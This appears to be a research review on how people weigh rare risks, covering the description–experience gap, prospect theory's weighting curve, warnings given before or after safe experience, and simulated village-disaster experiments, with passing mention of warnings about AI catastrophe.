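Klingebiel and Zhu ran one experiment with 214 students and another with 299 online workers. Some participants drew their own samples, some read records of those samples, and some read the same frequencies as exact probabilities. Everyone knew the possible outcomes. The difference between reading a record and reading a probability accounted for 33% of the gap. The rest came from the difference between drawing samples and reading records, but that difference was too imprecise to rule out chance. The main analysis excluded samples that missed an outcome or had fewer than five draws, so it covers only people who had seen the rare event. People who drew samples or read records chose the option with the higher expected payoff more often than people who read exact probabilities. Some of the apparent underweighting may therefore be a reasonable response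 to limited evidence.

Attention may also explain the gap that remains. De Palma and colleagues describe an experiment in which Fox and other researchers offered people $150 if a 12-sided die landed on 1 or 2 and nothing otherwise. Given this description, people chose as prospect theory predicts. When a table listed each of the 12 possible rolls and its payoff on a separate line, they chose more like people who learn from experience. The odds were the same, but the table showed ten separate rolls that paid nothing. People may weight an outcome by how often they see it, whether they experience it or read about it.

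### Four causes in one experiment

Because earlier studies changed several things at once, Cubitt and colleagues varied four possible causes separately. They had 198 people in Nottingham value gambles by choosing between each gamble and a series of certain sums. Decks of coloured cards represented the gambles, and each participant learned about the decks in one of five ways:

- Description: the participant read the percentage of each colour.
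- Full deck with a record: the participant turned over all 40 cards, knew that this was the whole deck and could see a record of the cards while choosing. Only the form of the information differed from description.
- Full deck without a record: the participant had to rely on memory.
- Full deck of unknown size: the participant had the record but did not know that the 40 cards were the whole deck, which made the odds ambiguous.
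- Partial deck: the participant saw only 18 cards, which introduced sampling error.

The overall gap was 9.35 percentage points, close to the 9.7 points in the meta-analysis. Of the four causes, only sampling error, among people who saw too few of the rare cards, had a statistically significant effect by itself. Changing the form of the information, removing the record and making the odds ambiguous all moved choices in the expected direction, but by amounts that could have been due to chance. When the cards people saw matched the proportions in the deck, they generally overweighted rare outcomes, however they had learned about them. A small gap remained even without sampling error. People who had no record gave some rare gains less weight than readers did, perhaps because they had forgotten some cards or doubted their memory.

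This is the strongest support for Fox and Hadar's position, although it has limits. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed small effects. The participants could not stop early, they knew both possible payoffs before they chose, and they could not lose money. The worst rare outcome was getting nothing instead of £16. They made their choices soon after seeing the cards and did not have to stay with one gamble over many rounds.

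Why experienced rare events carry too little weight seems to depend on the kind of experience. When people sample briefly and then choose once, the largest known cause is that many of them have seen the rare event too few times. A smaller gap usually remains when the samples match the described probabilities, and nobody has established its cause. When people choose repeatedly with full feedback, sampling error matters much less because they have met the event many times. The better explanation there is that they rely on a few remembered cases. This situation is closer to how people live with most hazards.

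### Outcomes that are both rare and extreme

Most of these experiments treat a rare event as easy to overlook, but the worst thing that has ever happened to someone is hard to forget. Earlier work found that when two outcomes are equally likely, people give extra weight to the best and worst outcomes they have experienced, apparently because these come to mind more easily. Catastrophes are rare and extreme, so their rarity should reduce the weight people give them, while their extremity should increase it.

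Mason and colleagues tested how rarity and extremity combine with 250 students at the University of Alberta, who made hundreds of choices with full feedback. For one group, the rare outcomes were also the most extreme. These students chose between a sure gain of 4 and a 10% chance of gaining 40. For the other group, the rare outcome was 0, which lay in the middle of the range. These students chose between a sure gain of 36 and a 90% chance of gaining 40. Both groups also made the equivalent choices between losses.

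Students who faced a rare loss of 40 took the gamble 79% of the time in the second half of the experiment, compared with 91% for students in the other group, whose rare bad outcome was getting 0 instead of a gain of 40. Similarly, students took the gamble 24% of the time when the rare good outcome was a gain of 40, but 7% of the time when it was avoiding a loss. Rare outcomes therefore had more influence when they were extreme, but not nearly enough to cancel the underweighting.

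The comparison is imperfect because it sets losses in one group against gains in the other. "Extreme" also meant only the worst result in the experiment, a loss of 40 points that came up about once in ten draws. A loss that killed people might leave a much stronger memory, but only after it had happened.

### When the event has never occurred

Some of these causes do not apply to an unprecedented catastrophe. The hot-stove effect and the delayed rebound both require an earlier bad event. Extreme outcomes also lose their advantage in memory, unless stories can take the place of experience. Mason and colleagues mention people who stay out of the sea for fear of sharks. Few of those people can have met a shark, so their fear must come from something other than their own experience.

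Sampling error, by contrast, is most complete for global catastrophes. In the laboratory, some people see a rare event too often, which partly offsets the many who see it too seldom. Everyone shares the same history of global catastrophes, so no group with different experience can correct the average. A record with no catastrophe is also consistent with both a real but rare danger and no danger at all, and experience alone cannot distinguish them.

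A warning makes people aware of a danger even if it doesn't include a probability. Klingebiel and Zhu report that people who knew all the possible outcomes before sampling showed little underweighting of the rare one and sometimes overweighted it. De Palma and colleagues caution that naming the outcomes may not help in the same way when people choose repeatedly with full feedback. A warning might therefore have more effect on someone deciding whether to adopt a new technology than on someone who already uses it every day.

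Recency and reliance on a few cases cannot further reduce the weight of an event that is missing from the whole record, but they can still lead people to overlook lesser events that hint at it, such as near misses and small accidents. If one case in ten contained a clear warning sign, a person who recalled three cases at random would miss it 73% of the time. Other causes operate even when nothing bad has happened. Someone who chooses whatever has worked better most of the time will choose the hazardous option, because it has worked every time. And if an outcome's influence grows with the number of times it appears, each uneventful day gives harmless outcomes more influence.

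Uncertainty about the odds also remains, and it is greater than in any of the gambles, where people who sampled could at least count a few losses. The experiments do not establish how this uncertainty would affect people's choices. It might make them avoid a danger they cannot measure, or let them treat a long safe run as good evidence that the danger is small.

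## What it means to overweight a described probability

Someone who reads about a disaster that has never happened can judge its risk only from the description. Prospect theory predicts that this person will act as if a small stated probability were larger than it is, and the 1992 version of the theory includes a formula for how much larger. The formula works fairly well for probabilities of at least a few percent. Most disasters that worry governments are far less likely than that, and the evidence suggests that some people overweight such small probabilities while others ignore them.

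### The weighting curve

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, calculated the decision weight of a possible loss as follows:

w(p) = p^g / [p^g + (1 − p)^g]^(1/g)

Here p is the stated probability, w(p) is its decision weight, and g is a number estimated from people's choices. If g is 1, the weight equals the probability. If g is below 1, people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. The median estimate of g was 0.69 for losses and 0.61 for gains.

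For a 10% chance of a loss, 0.1^0.69 is 0.204 and 0.9^0.69 is 0.930. These add up to 1.134, which becomes 1.200 when raised to the power 1/0.69. The weight is therefore 0.204 / 1.200, or about 17%. The same steps give the other weights in the table.

| Stated probability of a loss | Decision weight | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 4.0 |
| 5% | 11% | 2.2 |
| 10% | 17% | 1.7 |
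| 15% | 22% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.9 |
| 90% | 77% | 0.9 |

Above about 38%, the weights are lower than the probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman explain the shape of the weighting curve by diminishing sensitivity, meaning that people respond most to changes in probability near impossibility and certainty. Raising the chance of a loss from 0 to 10% adds 17 points of weight, because an impossible loss has become possible, while raising it from 40% to 50% adds only 6.

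In this version of the theory, unlikely outcomes get extra weight if they are at the extremes, as a catastrophe would be, and not just because they are rare. If a gamble has several possible losses, the weight of each one is w(the chance of doing at least that badly) minus w(the chance of doing worse). Suppose an activity carries a 1% chance of a disaster and a 9% chance of a minor accident. The disaster's weight is w(1%), which is 4%. The accident's weight is w(10%) minus w(1%), which is 17% minus 4%, or 13%. But a 10% chance of a moderate loss has a weight of only 6% if there is also a 40% chance of something worse.

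The curve is based on the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each spent three hours comparing gambles with sure amounts of money. The typical student considered a 1% chance of losing $200 as bad as losing $3 for certain, and a 1% chance of losing $400 as bad as losing $14 for certain. If the pain of a loss grows in proportion to its size raised to the power 0.88, these answers imply weights of 2.5% and 5.2%, so the 4% in the table is a compromise between them. Three of the students mostly preferred to take the risk when a loss was unlikely.

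The students received $25 whatever they chose, but small stakes do not seem to explain the overweighting. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment in Beijing in which students could earn about three times their normal monthly income. Those students still valued a 5% chance of a prize at three times its expected value.

Other studies have found the same pattern, but they agree more on the direction of the effect than on its size. In *QALYs without bias?*, which concerns choices about health, the median g for losses was 0.84, which gives a 10% chance a weight of 13% instead of 17%. In that study, 27% of the participants did not overweight small probabilities of loss in this way. In *The role of information search and its influence on risk preferences*, a described probability of 2.5% had an average weight of 16%, more than twice what the 1992 curve for losses gives.

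### Minute probabilities

Tversky and Kahneman considered their formula a reasonably good approximation for probabilities between 5% and 95%, a range that excludes even 1%. Little supports the formula at still lower probabilities. When p is tiny, the denominator is almost 1, so the weight is roughly p^0.69. A loss with a probability of one in a million has a weight of about 72 in a million. With the value of g for gains, the weight is about 220 in a million.

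*Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* extends another curve, fitted by Richard Gonzalez and George Wu, down to one in a million and arrives at a weight of about 2,000 in a million. For the most extreme of Gonzalez and Wu's participants, the weight would be 30,000 in a million. Their typical curve and the 1992 curve for losses are fairly close at a probability of 1%, with weights of about 9% and 4%, but they differ more than twentyfold at one in a million. Researchers have not measured decision weights for probabilities below 1%, so there is no data to choose between the two curves there.

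Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that people either ignore or overweight highly unlikely events, so they did not expect a smooth weighting curve to hold for such events. They repeated the warning in 1992. Experiments with insurance have since found both responses. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993), people bid real money for insurance against losing $4. The average bid was close to the expected loss at every probability except the lowest, 1%. At 1%, some people bid nothing and others bid much more than the expected loss of 4 cents. The same split appeared when the loss was $40, and it persisted over 50 rounds. Even over 50 rounds, though, a person facing a 1% chance each time has a 60% chance of never suffering the loss.

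Averages can hide this kind of split. If half of a group ignored a 1% risk and the other half treated it as 8%, the average weight would be 4%, as the 1992 curve predicts, although nobody would have given the risk that weight.

*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) found a similar division when large sums were at stake and the probabilities were very small. Many people would pay nothing for insurance, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. *Low-probability insurance decisions* (Schade, Kunreuther and Kaas, 2002) found that whether someone paid nothing or far too much depended on how concerned they were and was unrelated to how probable they judged the loss to be.

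People may pay nothing for insurance against a rare loss for several reasons. In the laboratory studies in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. They may have refused to protect themselves against losses below some threshold of probability, or large losses may not have felt bad in proportion to their size. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, suggest that finding out the probability of a rare event takes time and effort. A 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $200,000 is an expected loss of $2, and a sensible person might not spend an afternoon looking into it.

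Neglect also appears outside insurance. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein argue in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* that drivers think about one trip at a time, and that the danger of a single trip may be too small to make them fasten a seat belt. Over 40,000 trips, however, a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury per trip would add up to about 4%.

Perfors and Van Dam (2018), in *Human decision making in black swan situations*, tested probabilities as low as 1 in 10,000. More than 500 people recruited online each started with between 3,000 and 7,000 points and chose between two described gambles. For one group, the safer gamble had no risk of a loss, while the other offered larger gains but had a roughly 1 in 1,000 chance of losing every point. A small majority chose the safer gamble. For the second group, both gambles could lose every point, but the chance was 15 times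 higher in the riskier one. A clear majority of this group chose the riskier gamble.

People therefore seemed to notice whether a risk existed but pay little attention to its size. The number of points they could lose also made no detectable difference. The two groups differed in the same way when they chose a plan for 2,000 plays, although over that many plays a chance of 15 in 10,000 per play makes at least one total loss 95% likely, compared with 18% for a chance of 1 in 10,000. In a second experiment, the probabilities were ten times higher, which made the riskier gamble plainly worse on average. Most people in the second group still took it when choosing once, but they no longer preferred it for 2,000 plays.

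These were not catastrophes, since 7,000 points were worth 70 cents. Perfors and Van Dam also did not estimate decision weights, so their results are better evidence of people's insensitivity to tiny differences than of how much weight a tiny probability has. They speculate that parents who cannot be convinced that a vaccine is perfectly safe might respond better to a reminder that refusing it is also risky. If both choices carry a small risk, parents may pay more attention to the benefits.

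### Warnings without an agreed number

Few warnings about unprecedented dangers give a probability as definite as the ones in these gambles. Some use only words, some give a range, and some quote experts who disagree. The weighting formula cannot predict a reader's response to a warning until the reader has settled on a value of p.

Suppose one expert puts the chance of a disaster at 1% and another puts it at 10%. A reader who averages the two gets 5.5%, which has a weight of about 12% on the 1992 curve. A reader who believes the higher estimate gives the disaster a weight of 17%, and one who believes the lower estimate gives it 4%. A fourth reader may decide that nobody knows and ignore the risk. Verbal warnings leave even more room for interpretation, because "a small chance" doesn't specify a number. Perfors and Van Dam cite earlier evidence that people treat verbal and numerical statements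 of probability differently.

Research on ambiguity suggests that people usually give an unlikely loss more weight when its probability is vague. *Ambiguity preferences for health* reports that, for health losses, people gave events of unknown probability more weight than known probabilities wherever the matching probability was below 75%. For gains, there was little difference. In the insurance experiment by Schade and colleagues, more people offered to pay for insurance when the probability was ambiguous, and those who did offered more. A vague warning may therefore prompt more protection than a precise one about the same danger.

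Overweighting may also lead people to seek much the same protection whatever the size of the danger. When Schade and colleagues made the ambiguous probability 1,000 times higher, people's willingness to pay hardly changed. Worry predicted what they would pay much better than their probability estimates did.

Disagreement among experts is a different kind of uncertainty from a range they agree on. Michael Smithson's *Conflict Aversion* (1999) reports that people preferred sources who were vague but agreed to sources who were precise but conflicted, and found the conflicting sources less credible. Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther (2002), in *Determinants of priority for risk reduction*, found that people worried more about a risk, and gave higher priority to reducing it, when they believed that experts understood it. If disagreement makes experts look ignorant, it could reduce worry rather than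 increase it.

These results may be compatible. Participants in an insurance experiment know that the loss can happen and are unsure only how likely it is, so they have reason to be cautious. In a public dispute over a new technology such as AI, some experts say that the catastrophe could not happen at all. Readers who accept that the danger is real may give it more weight when the odds are uncertain, but those who doubt it may take the experts' disagreement as a reason to ignore it. The experiments on ambiguity mostly concern people who accept that the danger is real.

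### How descriptions change estimates

A reader who overweights a stated probability accepts the figure but gives it extra weight in the decision. A description can also lead the reader to overestimate the probability itself. Hertwig and Erev note that this further increases the influence of a rare event.

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Hertwig and Wulff describe a study in which researchers asked people to imagine events such as committing an armed robbery and being arrested. Afterwards, people judged the events to be more likely, and in some cases their behaviour changed too. Imagining an arrest gives no evidence about how often arrests happen, so their estimates presumably rose because they could now picture one more easily. Similarly, people become more confident that a statement is true after encountering it several times, even if it is false. Someone who reads the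 same disaster scenario in several places may treat each appearance as fresh support, although every version could come from a single author.

The other route is to divide a general danger into named parts, which psychologists call unpacking. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained its effect in 1994 in *Support Theory*. On their account, people judge the probability of a description by weighing the evidence that comes to mind for it against the evidence for the alternative:

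judged probability of A = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Here B is the alternative to A, and s is the support that each description brings to mind. Support depends on the wording rather than the event, so people can assign different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event. Naming the parts of A reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes each part more prominent, which usually raises s(A).

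Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause. The average answer was 58%. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the average probabilities added up to 73%, although the three categories together cover the same deaths.

Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, found that the wording of insurance policies could lead people to break basic laws of probability in hypothetical choices. In the best-known example, people offered slightly more for flight insurance that covered death from terrorism than for insurance that covered death from any cause. The second policy also covers terrorism, so it cannot be worth less. People apparently offered more for the first because the word "terrorism" brought to mind a danger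 that "any cause" did not.

Unpacking an event into its possible causes can correct an estimate that was too low. Someone asked about "an accident at the plant" may have forgotten that floods and power failures can cause one, and a list would remind them. Engineers make such lists for that reason. But a list also raises estimates when the possibilities on it are remote, and the reader may be unable to tell the two cases apart. A warning about AI catastrophe that names five routes to disaster could therefore raise a reader's estimate by more, or by less, than is warranted.

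The effects on belief and on weight do not simply multiply. Suppose a detailed scenario raises a reader's estimate from an accurate 1% to 3%. On the 1992 curve, tripling the estimate only doubles the weight, from 4% to 8%, which is eight times the true probability.

### Whether extra weight is a mistake

Psychologists usually treat overweighting as an error by the person making the choice. Peters, Adamou and colleagues (2020), in *What are we weighting for?*, argue that it may instead reflect a difference between what the experimenter and the participant know. The experimenter who sets up a gamble knows the probability exactly, but the participant may doubt the experimenter's honesty or wonder whether they have understood the rules. Outside the laboratory, stated probabilities are usually estimates and may be wrong.

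Such errors matter most for rare events, which a small sample tends to either miss or overstate. Peters and colleagues point out that the relative error is much smaller for common events. An event that occurs half the time, for example, will nearly always turn up between 35 and 65 times in 100 cases.

In their model, a cautious person adds a margin for error to each estimated probability and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the estimate p comes from T observations, the margin is √(p/T). With 100 observations, a 1% estimate rises by one percentage point to 2%, and the 99% estimate for the alternative rises by about 10 points to 109%. After rescaling, the rare event has a weight of about 1.8%, which is more than its estimated probability, and the common event has a weight below its estimate, as on the 1992 curve. These gaps between weight and estimate disappear as the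 number of observations grows.

A simpler version of the model assumes only that the decision maker expects a wider range of outcomes than the experimenter does. This gives a curve of the same general shape, but with weights and probabilities equal at 50%. When Peters and colleagues also let the centre of the range differ, their fit to Tversky and Kahneman's data was almost indistinguishable from that of the original formula. The shape of the curve is therefore not enough to show that people are making a mistake. The good fit also does not show that people reason as the model assumes, since many processes could produce the same shape.

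Caution may not explain the laboratory results, because the students in Tversky and Kahneman's study also overweighted unlikely gains, valuing a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14. A cautious person who distrusted the stated odds should have offered less for that gamble. Expecting a wider range of outcomes could explain why people overweight both unlikely gains and unlikely losses, but that is different from preparing for the worst.

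The description–experience gap is a harder problem for the proposal. People who learn by sampling must estimate probabilities from a limited number of observations, so under the model they have more reason to add a margin than people who read the exact odds. Yet they usually give rare events less weight. Peters and colleagues could reply that many samplers already underestimate the rare event's probability, and that the margin is too small to make up for it. The formula adds nothing for an event that has not occurred, because √(0/T) is zero. It therefore cannot justify precautions against an unprecedented catastrophe unless the person has some other reason to think it possible.

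The argument is stronger when the stated probability is a forecast. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the analyst's method is badly wrong and that the true figure is one in a thousand. The overall probability is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

or 11 times the analyst's figure. Doubt has this effect because a tiny probability has very little room to be too high and a great deal of room to be too low. Someone who acted as if the chance were 11 in a million would look biased to an observer who trusted the forecast.

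Peters and colleagues give the example of the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who on 28 February 2020 attributed Americans' fear of a coronavirus outbreak to a cognitive bias. A month later, the United States had a major outbreak. The case illustrates how a charge of overweighting depends on the probability the critic takes to be correct. A single example does not show that such fears are usually justified, because fears that come to nothing are easy to forget.

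Doubt about a forecast does not justify every response to it. In the example, if the chance of a serious error were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1%, the overall probability would be only 1.1 in a million, and the forecast would need almost no adjustment. Someone who pays the same for protection after the probability changes a thousandfold is not making this kind of adjustment. How much extra weight is reasonable depends on how often similar forecasts turn out to be wrong, and there is no direct record to check for a catastrophe that has never happened.

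## Warnings that compete with safe experience

Most people who face a hazard have both a description of it and their own experience. Most drivers, for example, have read about fatal accidents and have also driven for years without one. If people give rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learn about them from experience, someone with both kinds of information could err in either direction. In experiments that supply both, experience usually has the larger influence, but the description still has an effect, especially when it comes before the experience.

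Erev, in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, gives an example in which people chose 25 times between a certain loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. Both options lose 1 on average. The participants knew the odds throughout, but they saw no results for the first five rounds, and in those rounds they chose the certain loss 51% of the time. By comparison, when Kahneman and Tversky offered a certain loss of 5 or a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000, 80% of people chose the certain loss. From the sixth round on, Erev's participants saw what both options had paid. After five rounds of feedback, they were choosing the gamble 65% of the time.

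Anyone who believed the stated odds had no reason to switch. Even someone who doubted them would have learned little from five harmless rounds, because a gamble with a 1 in 20 chance of a loss produces that result 77% of the time. But the participants saw the gamble come out ahead, as it does in 19 rounds out of 20. Repetition alone probably didn't cause the switch, since the first five rounds were repeated choices too. The experimenters also paid for only one round, picked at random, so gains and losses could not average out.

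Erev attributes the switch to people relying on a few past cases, as they seem to do when they have no description at all. Hertwig and Wulff cite an analysis that found similar changes in other choices. Of 14 well-known patterns in choices from description, most disappeared or reversed after a few rounds of feedback, even though people could still see the full description.

### Warnings before and after safe experience

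Erev's participants read the odds before they gained experience, but warnings about real hazards often come after people have been exposed to them. For example, a regulator may discover a drug's side effect only after millions of people have taken the drug. Most of them have had safe experience with it, meaning a period of exposure without that harm.

Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings’ impact*, tested whether it matters if a warning comes before or after safe experience. Participants chose 100 times between two unmarked buttons. One button always paid 10 cents. The other paid 13 cents but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking away $15. One group read a warning about this loss before the first round, and the other read it after round 50, along with a statement that it had been true since the beginning.

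In rounds 51 to 100, the people who had read the warning late took more risk than those who had read it earlier, although by then both groups had read the same warning and had 50 rounds of experience. According to probability theory, the order in which people receive the same evidence should not affect what they conclude from it. The 50 harmless rounds were also weak evidence against the warning, because a 1 in 1,000 risk per round produces 50 harmless rounds 95% of the time.

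| Feedback | Risky choices after an early warning | Risky choices after a late warning |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome of the chosen button only | 44% | 63% |
| Outcomes of both buttons | 53% | 80% |
| Outcomes of both buttons, with any $15 loss postponed to the end | 46% | 71% |

The difference in the first experiment could be due to chance, but the differences in the other two probably are not. The second experiment also rules out the possibility that people warned early avoided the risky button because they had seen less of its good results. That could happen if people got feedback only on the button they chose, but this experiment gave feedback on both, so the two groups had seen the same outcomes. In the third experiment, the loss could not occur during the game, so Barron and colleagues did not have to exclude anyone for experiencing it.

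The late warning still had some effect. In the first experiment, people pressed the risky button 84% of the time before reading it and about 63% of the time afterwards.

Part of the difference between the groups came from habit. People tended to repeat their recent choices, and those without a warning had spent 50 rounds mostly pressing the risky button. Barron and colleagues estimate that these earlier choices explained about 80% of the difference immediately after the late warning, but only 10% to 30% over the whole second half. They attribute the rest to the early warning itself having more influence. That division depends on their statistical model, in which any difference that recent choices cannot explain counts as an effect of the warning.

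In the first half of a fourth experiment, 60 participants spent 50 rounds only watching what the two buttons would have paid, and then they began to choose for money. The timing of the warning no longer made a detectable difference, and even people who had read it first took the risk 77% of the time. Barron and colleagues conclude that a warning should come when people start making the decision it concerns. Sex education might therefore have less effect when it is given years before students have to make decisions about sex than when it is given closer to that time.

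However, sixty people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. *Better early than never* reports three experiments with 1,037 people. Descriptions had more influence when people received them before sampling outcomes than after. When the description came first, people's choices did not depend on whether they then saw the rare event. An early description may therefore matter even if people don't have to decide anything at the time.

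The early warning did not necessarily lead to better choices, because a reasonable person could choose either button. The risky button paid an average of 11.5 cents a round, so people who disregarded the warning could expect to earn more. Over 100 rounds, it offered about a 90% chance of making $13 and a 10% chance of losing $15 at least once, which would wipe out the winnings. The other button guaranteed $10.

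Barron and colleagues therefore gave another 50 people a full description of both buttons and no feedback. When they had to pick one button for all 100 rounds, only 28% picked the risky one. By this standard, the early warning brought people closer to the choice they would make with all the facts. But people tend to overweight small probabilities they read about, so a choice from description is not a neutral standard either.

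Barron and colleagues also cite cases from outside the laboratory. In 1995, after 61 reported incidents, including four deaths, the US Food and Drug Administration ordered its strongest warning for cisapride, a drug for digestive problems. Use then fell by 17% among first-time users but rose by 2% among repeat users. Safe experience could explain this difference, but repeat users also knew that the drug helped them and that they had tolerated it so far, which is evidence about their own risk.

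The second case is harder to interpret. In 2003 the American recording industry sued 261 people for sharing music illegally. Downloading fell by 14%, but the average user acquired 63 files, up from 59. This suggests that the lawsuits mainly deterred light users. Heavy users had more experience of getting away with it, but they may also have cared more about music or worried less about risk, as Barron and colleagues acknowledge.

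### When people discount a description

The amount of experience also mattered in other experiments, but not always in the same direction. In *Timing of descriptions shapes experience‐based risky choice*, Weiss‐Cohen, Konstantinidis and Harvey (2020) introduced descriptions at different points in a series of choices. The descriptions changed behaviour more when people had little experience of the task. But when people could also see the forgone payoffs, meaning what the other option would have given them, descriptions had more effect after longer experience. Barron and colleagues found the opposite with the same kind of feedback, so the case for early warnings is less certain when people can see forgone payoffs.

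Viúdez, Keating and Arantes (2021), in *The description-experience gap and its relation to instructional control*, cite two gambling studies in which people who had personal experience appeared to ignore descriptions altogether. One is Lejarraga and Gonzalez (2011), *Effects of feedback and complexity on repeated decisions from description*. Research on how people follow instructions has found the opposite, that people keep to a description even when they have experience of their own. Viúdez and colleagues suspect that the material in the two gambling studies was too difficult.

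The tasks may also have given people no reason to use the description. Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2018), in *Task complexity moderates the influence of descriptions in decisions from experience*, found that descriptions that matched people's experience made little difference in simple tasks, because people could easily learn the same thing from the outcomes. People who read such a description carefully may therefore make the same choices as people who ignore it. A better test describes something people have not experienced, as the warning about the $15 loss did. The late warning in that experiment reduced risky choices by about 20 percentage points, so people had not ignored it.

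Hertwig and Wulff write that very complicated descriptions also seem to have little influence. They list other reasons why warnings fail, unrelated to safe experience. People may resent a warning that seems to restrict their freedom, and some then take the risk to assert themselves. A warning that most people with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination may also make skipping it seem normal.

Outside the laboratory, many people never read the warning. Conzola's *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness* describes a consistent finding that people who are more familiar with a product are less likely to notice, read, remember or obey its warnings. But how familiar people say they are with a product is only weakly related to how much they have used it. Someone can feel that they know a product without having any safe experience of it, so a disregarded warning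 does not by itself show that experience outweighed it.

### Choices between a described and an experienced option

In the experiments above, people had both a description and experience of the same option. In other decisions, they have experience of one option and only a description of the other, for example when a family compares the town where it lives with one it has read about. If people always gave more weight to experience, the family's own town would have an advantage.

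Tiede and colleagues found that participants favoured neither the described nor the experienced gamble, and suggest that people put both into a common form to compare them. People also tended to draw more samples from an experienced gamble when the other gamble was described than when both were experienced, perhaps because they wanted to know it as well as they knew the described one.

But the samples in these experiments were free and involved no commitment, whereas years of living in a town create habits, friendships and a household that is expensive to move. The results give some reason to think that people do not dismiss an alternative just because they have read about it rather than tried it, but they do not show how readily people will give up something they have used for years.

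### News of disasters in three villages

People who live near a hazard also hear about what happens to their neighbours, and in 2016 Newell, Rakow and colleagues published research on how such news affects risk-taking. In an article for UNSW, the Australian university, Newell describes a simulated landscape in which people, mostly students, chose where to live in each of 400 rounds. There were three villages:

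- The safe village never had a disaster, but it paid fewer points than the others did in a harmless round.
- The second village had a disaster in about 10 of every 100 rounds, which damaged about 9% of its houses.
- The third village had a disaster in only about 1 of every 100 rounds, but it damaged about 90% of the houses.

A house in either of the risky villages had the same chance of damage in any round:

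0.10 × 0.09 = 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009, or 0.9%

Liang, Rakow and colleagues (2022), in *The day after the disaster*, give further details. The safe village paid about 10 points a round, and their figures imply that the risky villages paid about 15 when nothing happened. In one half of the experiment, damage to a participant's house cost an average of 541 points, which made the three villages equally good on average. In the other half it cost 819 points, and the average for a risky village was

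0.991 × 15 − 0.009 × 819 ≈ 7.5 points a round,

a quarter less than in the safe village. The frequency and size of the disasters, and the damage they caused, stayed on the screen throughout.

The three groups differed only in how much news they received. The first group learned of a disaster only if it damaged their own house. The second heard about any damage in the village where they were living, and the third heard about damage in either risky village. The third group took the most risk.

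Newell's explanation is that full news reinforced the impression that nothing bad usually happens in the risky villages. In about 89% of rounds, neither village had a disaster, and the more frequent kind of disaster spared 91 houses out of 100, so people who received all the news mostly learned that nothing had happened.

The hot-stove effect could also have contributed. People who moved to the safe village and received only local news no longer learned what happened in the risky villages, so they couldn't correct the impression left by a recent disaster. People with news of every village kept seeing harmless rounds. If so, the extra news may have reduced excessive caution, at least in the half of the experiment where the risky villages were no worse on average.

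This finding is in doubt, however. Liang and colleagues report a registered replication, in which the researchers committed to a plan in advance, that compared local news with news of all the villages. It had 242 participants, about twice as many as the same two groups in the original experiments combined, and did not find that more news increased risk-taking. The original results may have been due to chance, or the effect may be too small or too fragile to show up reliably.

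Newell also mentions two real disasters after which information seemed to reduce people's sense of risk. House sales after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California suggested that buyers saw less risk as information about the location and rate of earthquakes spread. Some buyers may have learned that the house they wanted was in a safer place. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, people outside the affected area became less worried about waves high enough to justify evacuation. They may have been comparing those waves with the enormous ones they had just seen on the news, in which case a vivid disaster, rather than uneventful experience, reduced their concern.

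Newell suggests that warnings should count disasters over long periods, such as ten floods in 50 years. The phrase "one-in-100-year flood" may lead people to think that no other flood will come for 99 years. The village experiment did not test this advice.

### What people do after a disaster

A disaster gives people the experience that a warning only describes, but its effect on their behaviour may not last. Liang and colleagues combined seven village experiments, including the originals and the replication. Of the 841 students, 681 suffered damage to their house at least once. After the first disaster, 70% of them moved to another house in the next round, but only 25% moved in the round after that.

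The size of the disaster affected how far people moved. After a rare disaster that damaged most of the village, 52% left for a different village, compared with 28% after a frequent, smaller disaster. The personal risk was the same in both cases, so the difference fits earlier research in which people were especially afraid of hazards that could kill many at once. But people may also have thought that a small disaster had exposed a problem with their house, since most of their neighbours had escaped. About a third of those affected by a small disaster moved to another house in the same village. The participants had also chosen where to live before the disaster, so those in one risky village may have differed from those in the other.

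Many people who left a risky village moved to the other risky village. Only 31% of those affected by a large disaster and 21% of those affected by a small one moved to the safe village.

In another 261 cases, students suffered at least three disasters, and only about a fifth moved to the safe village after each one. Anyone who moved there and then suffered another disaster must have returned to a risky village first. These cases leave out everyone who moved to safety for good after one or two disasters, so they show that some people keep returning to a danger but not how common that is. Returning was also not clearly a mistake in the rounds where all the villages had the same average payoff.

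Hertwig and Wulff describe a similar return to old habits among young drivers. After a severe collision, the drivers made fewer rapid starts, hard stops and sharp turns for at least two months. In the third month these behaviours increased, but they remained less common than before the collision. The drivers may have become less cautious because they had accumulated safe trips, but some may also have been recovering from injuries or shock.

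Other people's losses had much less effect than a person's own. In the villages, damage to someone's own house raised the chance that they would move by 53 percentage points after a large disaster and 45 after a small one. When a disaster damaged neighbouring houses but missed theirs, the increases were 14 and 8 percentage points. A disaster in a different village had no detectable effect. People always lost a few points by moving, so staying after a near miss could be sensible, especially for someone who believed the stated odds and knew that the next round was no more dangerous than the last.

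### Volcanoes, floods and terrorism

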